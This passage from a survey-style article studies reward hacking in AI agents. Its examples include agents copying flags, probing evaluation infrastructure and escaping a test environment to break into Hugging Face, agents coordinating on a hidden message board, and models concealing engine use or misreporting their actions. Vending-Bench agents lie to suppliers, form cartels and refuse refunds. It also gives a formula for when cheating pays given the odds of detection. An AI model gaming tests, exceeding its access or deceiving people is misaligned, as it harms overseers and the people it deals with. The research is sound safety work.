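Rubrics often have several items for the same requirement, which makes random omission less effective. If three items share a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar items together, which raised late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. Neither method adds criteria that the rubric lacks. On average, omission reduces every item's contribution by the same proportion, so four easy items still outweigh a critical item with a weight of 3.

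### Charging for unnecessary and false content

Ryu and colleagues address the omissions directly with a reward called FORK. A language model divides the answer into sentences and judges whether each one is both necessary and factually correct. The share of sentences that pass is the precision, P. If C is the ordinary weighted coverage of the rubric, the basic reward is

2PC / (P + C).

An answer that covers 80% of the rubric but in which only 25% of the sentences are useful scores 0.38. One that covers 50% with 60% useful sentences scores 0.55, although the weighted sum would score the first higher. The formula also gives a low score to an answer that says little to avoid errors. A single true sentence that covers 5% of the rubric has perfect precision but scores only 0.10, while a plain average of P and C would give it 0.53. When the researchers trained with the plain average, coverage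 fell to 26.2%.

To decide which sentences are necessary, the grader matches them to rubric items. Each item is worth one credit, split among the sentences that address it, so if five sentences repeat a point, each gets a fifth. Sentences whose total credit is too low count as unnecessary. In a check on 40 answers, removing about 40% of the sentences this way caused almost no loss of coverage.

| Reward for the medical policy | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to the original model | Characters |
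|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum plus two general items | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general items in the middle row required necessary content and factual correctness, the same qualities that FORK measures. They barely helped, probably because they were only two items in a long sum and the policy could make up for failing them by meeting other items. FORK applies both requirements to every sentence, and low precision limits the whole reward. The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 10.6% to 68.0% because it compares FORK with the best of the other coverage rewards, which added new items during training.

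Coverage fell by about three points, but a version that gave coverage slightly more weight restored it to 35.8%. Its answers were less than half as long as those from the weighted sum. In science, where the weighted sum did less damage, that version raised the share of questions on which the judge preferred the trained model from 38.6% to 61.5%. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for overall judgements as Mahmoud and colleagues, and those instructions favour short and accurate answers. With different instructions, the judge still preferred FORK's medical answers to the original model's on 84.8% of questions.

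### Attacking the rubric before training

A designer can also look for omissions before a policy finds them. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes an answer that meets every rubric item but contains a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric so that the bad answer no longer gets full marks. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would pass, so the revised rubric checks the city's location too. This repeats for up to seven rounds. Cognition's maintainers did something similar by hand when they tried to get bad code past their own checks.

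The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time. The revised rubrics did so 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Revision only increased the number of items per rubric from 4.36 to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the improvement came mostly from better items. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answers.

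Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons across three models, including every comparison that corrected for length or style. But the training used general chat questions instead of medical ones, and the researchers call the results only indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking. An attacking model can also miss faults that a policy would find over thousands of attempts.

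### What the repairs leave open

The effects are not directly comparable because the experiments used different models, judges and scores. FORK probably has the strongest medical result. A judge without a rubric preferred FORK's policy to the original model on 68.0% of questions, compared with 65.4% for the policy trained only on preferences, and FORK's policy also covered more of the rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the policy trained on grouped items to the original model in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original in 80%.

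The repairs also address different faults, so a designer could combine them, for example by attacking a rubric before training and then using FORK's reward. None of them makes the judge more accurate, and FORK relies on it even more because it needs verdicts on every sentence. Ryu and colleagues chose the training judge that agreed best with three frontier models, but when it judged each sentence directly, its verdicts correlated with theirs at only 0.70 on factual correctness and 0.53 on necessity. A policy trained for long enough might learn which false statements this judge accepts.

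## Evaluations that count a right answer however it was obtained

A judge who works from a checklist can misread an answer. Evaluators avoid that problem by setting questions with one known answer, so a program can check whether the model's answer matches. This check is almost free of error, but it doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer, looked it up or found the evaluator's own copy. Similarly, when mathematics is graded on final answers, a model can get credit for a right number reached through wrong reasoning. An agent with a computer and an internet connection has many more ways to get the answer without doing the task.

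### Flags and answer keys

Many security evaluations use "capture the flag" exercises, which come from competitions for human hackers. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a competitor has to exploit a vulnerable system or examine software files to find a secret string, called the flag, and submit it. This works as a test if nobody can guess the flag and the intended weakness is the only way to reach it. The criterion is then very narrow, but the agent has little control over it.

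The second condition often fails. Cybench is built from past competitions, and competitors or organisers have posted solutions to many of its challenges online. NIST found agents searching for these walkthroughs and sometimes copying the flag from them. Only OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 succeeded this way, and GPT-5 did so more often than the older o3. Evaluators could make copied flags useless by generating a new flag for every attempt, but agents could still follow the steps in the walkthrough.

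Search questions are harder to protect. A tester might give five clues about an obscure person and grade only the name. The tester can't forbid web searches, because searching is the task, but the benchmark's questions and answers may also be on the web. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview of cheating cases, cites Anthropic's investigation of BrowseComp, a benchmark of this kind.

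The effect on scores is easy to calculate. If a model solves a share s of the tasks and gets the answer some other way on a share c of the rest, its score is

s + (1 − s)c.

A model that solves 20% of the problems and finds the answers to a quarter of the rest by cheating scores 40%, so it ranks above a stronger model that solves 30% and never cheats.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this gap with 22 models, 23 offensive security tasks and three versions of the instructions, and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. In the formula, that makes c about 21%. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates. The honest rate may understate ability, though, because a model that looked up a flag might have been able to find it properly.

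Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites a NIST figure of 0.3% of Cybench logs, whereas in the new study cheated passes alone made up about 15% of attempts under ordinary instructions. The strictest instructions, which listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate at which models cheated from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the evaluation's own infrastructure.

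### The UK study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its own analysis, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, in July 2026. It defines cheating as going outside a task's scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a shortcut that the task was not meant to permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. They had to find flags in simulated environments, for example by reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a vulnerability. The models were therefore supposed to hack, but only within set limits, and nobody prompted them to cheat. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran each model 475 times.

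Another language model read the reasoning and actions in every run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that staff had already identified. The monitor could still miss cases, so AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. 0dev's *UK AI Safety Institute Reports Cheating Behaviors in Frontier AI Models* calls this the highest rate and gives 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs, so these rates are 67, 60 and 37 runs. The difference between the two OpenAI models could easily be chance, but the difference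 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably isn't.

These are attempts to cheat, whereas Kouremetis's main figures are for cheating that produced a pass. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating that has inflated one. This review protects the published scores, but it takes time, and reviewers can miss cheating.

Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI infers that it depends on training methods, including training meant to align a model with its developer's intentions, as well as on raw ability. The models also differed in how they cheated. 0dev's summary associates the GPT models with internet searches and the Claude models with attempts to get around their environment's restrictions.

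In the most serious case, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The model did no damage and obtained no information, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

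AISI tried an easier way to detect cheating, asking the models afterwards, and found that they did not reliably admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and often acknowledged an action but called it allowed. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but this makes little difference to someone relying on the score, which is inflated just as much either way.

AISI also examined the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while they work, though it had full access to this for only three of the five models. The models often cheated without writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes before each action, and it rarely wrote any before those that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

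MIRI's overview includes more explicit examples, in which OpenAI models in training wrote out plans to fool a test. Reading a model's reasoning can therefore catch some cheating, but reasoning that doesn't mention cheating is weak evidence that the model didn't cheat. AISI's monitor read actions as well as reasoning.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, agents had to exploit specified software vulnerabilities. ZeroPath, a security company, explains that a good score required secret strings and that the agents went to Hugging Face to get them. It quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, from the agent's point of view, the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

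OpenAI (2026) said that the environment gave the models no direct internet access. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. After the incident, the company deactivated it and restricted researchers' access to it.

METR (2026) describes OpenAI agents using an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack over several days. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they used the board to look for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, puts the totals at roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

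Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on July 7 to 13, so it looks less closely at related incidents earlier in training and at a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The report states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

The tasks may be part of the explanation. EHO Musings, a newsletter, reports that nearly a quarter of them had never been completed by any OpenAI model, and that METR judged at least 30% of the exploits impossible with the required vulnerability. An agent that correctly reported that an exploit was impossible would have expected no credit. It could score on such a task only by cheating, like the coding agents whose tests contradicted their instructions.

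Zhong and colleagues set those coding tasks to detect cheating. An evaluator could use impossible security tasks in the same way, but would have to know which tasks were impossible and be able to contain whatever the agents tried.

The scored event was as narrow as in any other flag exercise, but the agents had much more control over it than the designers had planned. An agent's control depends partly on the test's setup, including where the answers are and what the agent can reach. In a hacking test, it also depends on the ability being measured, because an agent that can solve the hardest tasks may also be able to get past the barriers around the answers. A test that is sound for a weak agent can therefore be unsafe to use with a stronger one.

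The message board may have mattered too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind that rarely cheated alone.

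Catching the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid's experiments don't establish what drove the agents in July, but they suggest that testing agents one at a time could badly underestimate how often a group will cheat.

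### A chess engine and "your ability"

AISI's definition of cheating depends on what a task permits, which is sometimes unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier chess experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The instructions said that the evaluation measured "your ability to play chess", and specifically the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. The model scored only if it won. The environment contained Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, and the instructions did not prohibit using it.

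GPT-6 Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned using the engine in its final report. Hoang then changed "your ability" to "your own ability" and linked the phrase to a short definition requiring the decisions under test to come from the model's own thinking. In five games with this wording, the model read the definition first, played without the engine and lost every time.

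Hoang next looked for the smallest change that would work without banning tools. Hoang tried 41 versions three times each, then ran five of them ten more times.

| Wording | Games in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" (original) | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own ability", with the full definition | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| Definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
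| Definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Five games alone would be weak evidence, since a model that used the engine in a third of games would still avoid it in all five about 13% of the time. The further runs make the effect hard to dismiss. Hoang's choice of the most promising wordings doesn't bias their results, because they were new games.

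Hoang argues that in the original result, the model may have failed to infer an unstated rule rather than decided to break one. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to use tools, and a person asked to show their accounting ability would probably open a spreadsheet. The grading stayed the same throughout, so a model trying to win by any means would have kept using the engine. GPT-6 Astra stopped using it as soon as the wording changed, which meant giving up a near-certain win.

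On the other hand, a tester can't learn how well a model plays chess from moves an engine chose. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the model should choose its own moves. The final reports also don't mention the engine, which is some evidence against the idea that the model thought it was a normal tool. If it did, it had no obvious reason to leave the engine out, though it may not have thought it worth mentioning. Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objects that a tester can try many wordings and see which one works, but a user needs the right behaviour the first time.

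The original result counts as evaluation gaming under the definition used for tests generally, because the model got a high score without having the ability under test. The evaluator should reject the score whatever the model intended. Calling the model a cheat requires more than that, and here the charitable reading seems at least as plausible as the hostile one. AISI's cases are stronger evidence of misconduct where a model broke a rule stated in the task.

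### The same scenarios, very different models

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

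| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8%. With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

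Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary and meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion did free the space, so a score based only on free megabytes would reward it despite the damage to the other team. A criterion that also covered other teams' files would have prevented this, while hiding an answer key or locking down the scorer would not have.

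Every model faced the same scenarios, so the spread must come largely from the models. A criterion that one agent exploits in most runs may be nearly safe with another. Two models from one developer can also differ widely, as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon do. Thaman (2026) reports similar evidence in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models identical multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or inferring the answer from nearby files. How often the models took these shortcuts varied with post-training, the stage that turns a model that predicts text into an assistant or agent.

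If one experiment tests a broad criterion on a model like Claude Fable 5.2 and another tests a narrow criterion on a model like Grok 4.7, the difference in cheating may have nothing to do with the criteria.

### Models that act on what they expect the grader to want

A model may also have a low rate of cheating either because it is trying to do what the user asked or because it expects to be caught. A reward-seeking model does whatever it thinks will earn a good score, and treats its instructions mainly as evidence about how it will be graded. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* argues that the model in the Hugging Face incident behaved this way and tried to satisfy the grader instead of the user. The post also mentions that the model was running with reduced refusals on hacking requests, which may have removed another restraint.

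OpenAI looks for a related sign in its models' chains of thought. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" to mean reasoning there about how the model will be graded or rewarded. This can reveal a model's attention to the grader, but only when the model writes such reasoning down, and AISI's results suggest that models often don't.

The tendency may have worse effects than inflated scores. Anthropic's August 2026 study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, showed that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways, as Faisal reports. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on real coding tasks had a similar result.

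A simple calculation shows why such a model can be hard to recognise. Suppose it has a chance h of succeeding honestly and a chance k of producing the right answer by cheating. It believes that the evaluator will detect a cheat with probability d, and that a detected cheat scores zero. If it cares only about its expected score, it cheats when

k(1 − d) > h.

With h = 0.2 and k = 0.9, the model cheats if it thinks the chance of detection is below about 78%. If the task is impossible, h is zero and the model cheats whenever it thinks detection is less than certain. Deducting a point for a detected cheat would lower the first threshold to about 37% and the second from 100% to about 47%.

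A broader criterion usually makes k smaller because there is more to fake, and a better monitor makes d larger. Either can stop the cheating without changing what the model is trying to do. If the model in the example thinks detection is 95% likely, it works honestly and behaves on this task like a model that would never cheat. Whether the evaluator matches a flag or judges overall quality, good behaviour shows that the model expected honesty to be the better strategy. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show what the model would do if it believed nobody was checking.

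Gray Swan's lowest rates are compatible with either explanation and don't favour the worse one. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI similarly warns that observing no failures in its own tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

Researchers can separate the two explanations by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about the grader, as in the earlier experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro. In Hoang's chess game, a tester could keep the clear definition of "own ability" and add a credible statement that nobody will check whether the model used an engine. A model that had misread the original wording should still choose its own moves, while one that cared only about the score would have a reason to use Stockfish again.

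## Agents told to earn money or win an audience

Broad outcomes such as profit or health should be harder to fake than an answer that only has to match the expected one, because they depend on other people or the physical world. An agent can copy a flag from a website, but to make a profit it has to find customers who will pay more than its suppliers charge.

### Rewards taken from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data. They propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measured consequences in the world, such as profit, sales, health metrics, exam results and energy consumption. A grounded reward can still be narrow. Profit depends on nearly everything a business does, but a "like", another of their examples, is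 a single click.

Silver and Sutton would have a neural network choose and combine these signals so that the agent follows a user's wishes. If a user asked to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The combination would then be adjusted according to how satisfied the user was, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable agent would find terrible ways to maximise any of these rewards. If a wearable tracker counts the user's steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker, which would record false steps without making the user fitter. It could also force the user to exercise under threat of death, which would produce real steps and probably make the user fitter, but nobody would accept the method. An agent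 rewarded for a user's Spanish exam results could similarly bribe the examiner, or steal money to hire excellent tutors.

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to reply that their reward would adapt. Silver has said in a podcast that a system making too many paperclips would notice people's distress and change what it was optimising. Byrnes answers that if every available combination of signals leads a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. If the goal is the user's satisfaction, the agent can gain by pressuring the user or tampering with the feedback.

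The disagreement depends heavily on how capable the agent is. Byrnes accepts that designers can now stop a misbehaving agent, change its reward and train it again, but he thinks this will fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy repeatedly, which has a similar limit because the person has to keep up with the agent. Byrnes also exempts current language models from his argument because they get most of their behaviour from human text. Experiments on today's models can't settle what the future agents he describes would do, but they can show whether milder versions of the problem already occur.

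### A vending machine for a year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the site. It looks for suppliers online, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to exploit the model, others go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

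The instructions tell the agent to maximise profit and its bank balance, and tell it that only the balance at the end of the year counts. Although the balance is a single number, it is a broad measure because almost every decision affects it. The agent can do little to change it except by doing business.

Knowing about the test did little for one model that was told to earn money. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine test and recalled the paper about it, including that each product had a price sensitivity and a base level of sales. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. Remembering a published fix can be enough to pass a coding benchmark, but a model that remembers how the simulated customers work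 still has to earn the money.

### What the agents did to earn it

The money was hard to fake, but several models lied to get it. The table shows average balances from single-agent runs alongside conduct that Andon Labs reported. Some of that conduct comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version in which several agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each separately.

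| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied, joined or proposed price cartels, refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
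| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Deceived suppliers, falsely told a customer it had processed a refund, tried to coordinate prices |

The entry for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news summary. For the September models, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows it made the figure up. This excludes honest mistakes about prices, which are common.

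In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00. The supplier matched the invented price, which cut the cost per soda by 26%. In another run, the model multiplied the actual prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices.

Claude Opus 5 behaved more ruthlessly, proposing or joining price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it identified that price fixing might violate US competition law but later moved towards similar schemes anyway. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, and paid $8.54 in refunds over the six games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, also formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs'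 other business simulations.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which earned much less than Claude Opus 4.7. Honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, accepted supplier prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, explains that Anthropic had removed training in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents. Andon Labs linked that training to dishonest dealing, so removing it could have made the model both more honest and worse at business. GPT-6 Astra later earned the highest balance in the table without lying.

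As in Gray Swan's scenarios, models behaved very differently on the same task. The balance neither required nor penalized dishonesty. A developer who trained a model directly on the balance would reinforce any lie that saved money.

### What a longer run would punish

The common defense of profit as a measure, that cheats eventually lose their customers and partners, holds only if the injured party finds out, can respond, and does so before the measurement ends.

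Whether an agent profits from refusing a refund can depend on how long the simulation runs. Suppose a customer wants $3 back, will bring in 50 cents of profit a week if refunded, and will never return if refused. Refusing is then more profitable only if fewer than six weeks remain. But Andon Labs lists the day of the week, season, weather and price as the factors that drive sales, and doesn't mention how the machine has treated its customers. If refusals don't affect sales, a longer simulation wouldn't make them less profitable, although they might hurt a real business.

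Keeping duplicate shipments is also risky, because a supplier may notice at its next stock check and stop delivering. Inventing a competitor's quote is safer for the agent, because the supplier usually can't see what competitors charge and may believe the lie for years.

A Ukrainian news report, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), describes a price cartel in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost each of them $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

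With some invented sales figures, we can see when this pays. Suppose three machines sell 30 bottles a day in total, customers always choose the cheapest, and machines with equal prices share the sales equally. At $2.15, each agent earns $6.50 a day. One that drops to $2.14 earns $19.20 on the first day. If the others respond with a price war that brings the price down to $1.60, each agent earns $1 a day from then on. With D days left, keeping the agreement is better if

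6.5D > 19.2 + (D − 1),

which is true when at least four days remain. If the rivals merely match $2.14, as Claude Opus 5 did, the price-cutter still earns $6.40 a day afterwards. Breaking the agreement then pays unless more than 128 days remain.

A longer run can therefore discourage an agent from breaking a truce, but it also makes a stable cartel more valuable. Customers lose money to the cartel, but this doesn't reduce the agent's balance as long as they keep buying, so someone outside the market would have to punish the collusion. The agents had an address for contacting management, but they only ever received a reply saying that the report had arrived and that management might or might not act, and management never intervened.

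### Can markets restrain the agents?

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models another way that markets could restrain an agent. The agent has computing capacity A. It spends b on something that raises a proxy score, such as passing tests without solving the problem, and the rest on useful work. It chooses b to maximise

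m · Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, f is the proxy score and m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss.

If many agents neglect useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to return to it. But the neglect also makes the economy-wide loss more likely, which reduces m without affecting the proxy score and so makes useful work less attractive. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied little neglect, though this is weak evidence about real economies.

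Pinter's theory covers agents that divert effort from making a profit, but the agents in Vending-Bench cheated other people to make one. The price mechanism doesn't protect against this, because the cheating raised the firm's profit.

### Real businesses, 77 hours

Measuring a broad outcome too early can reward an agent for hardly trying. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reported on 15 businesses that AI agents had devised and run with real money. Three models ran five businesses each and started each business with $1,000, and Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

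| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, partly because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it. Most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so after about three days profit reflects spending more than skill. Waiting a year would make profit a better test, but it would delay the feedback and let luck affect the result more.

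### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

Andon Labs tells agents to make money but doesn't train them on the results. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did train models to win over an audience. Two language models with 8 billion parameters each wrote sales pitches, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Other language models played the buyers, voters and readers, and El and Zou trained the two models on the texts these audiences preferred.

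| Setting | Gain in the measure | Rise in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The misconduct rose even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The percentages don't show how common it became. A rise of 188.6% could mean going from 1 post in 100 to about 3, or from 10 to about 29.

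Each sale or vote in these simulations was a narrow event, a choice that a model made after reading a text. That choice could depend on the text's tone, clarity, apparent honesty and many other features, but not on whether the product worked, because there was no product to use and there were no repeat purchases. A false claim that sounded plausible therefore had the same effect as a true one. Similarly, the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera only had to look as if it was grasping the object.

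Simulated approval is therefore closer to a narrow event that the writer can easily produce. Repeat purchases over a year would be a broader measure, because buyers would learn whether the claims were true. Voters and readers may never learn that, so even real votes and engagement would protect less against false claims than repeat sales would.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI first explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

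OpenAI published a longer explanation in May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

A thumbs-up is a narrow event. It records one reaction to one answer, usually before the user could know whether the advice was any good, and a model can earn it by being pleasant. It is as grounded as the "likes" on Silver and Sutton's list because it comes from a real person, but that only ensures that someone was pleased, not that the answer helped.

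More ratings would not have fixed this. OpenAI had also tested the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations looked good. Some expert testers had noticed something the ratings missed, though they could only say that the model's behaviour felt slightly off overall. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured flattery specifically.

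### When a fixed goal becomes catastrophic

Withdrawing the update was easy because the model did nothing to prevent it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when the agent is far more capable. They define a consequentialist objective as one that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but does little harm. The second is the best result the designer could expect if a highly capable agent fully optimised a reward unrelated to those wishes. The researchers expect this to be much worse, because the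 agent would rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

The main theorem assumes that:

- The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and come from the same distribution.
- Those values are also unrelated to what the agent can bring about.

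To stay above the threshold V, the proxy must then contain at least

(1/p) · [V log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here u is the value of the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, one can average over the possible environments how likely a capable agent would be to achieve it if it tried, and p is the highest such average.

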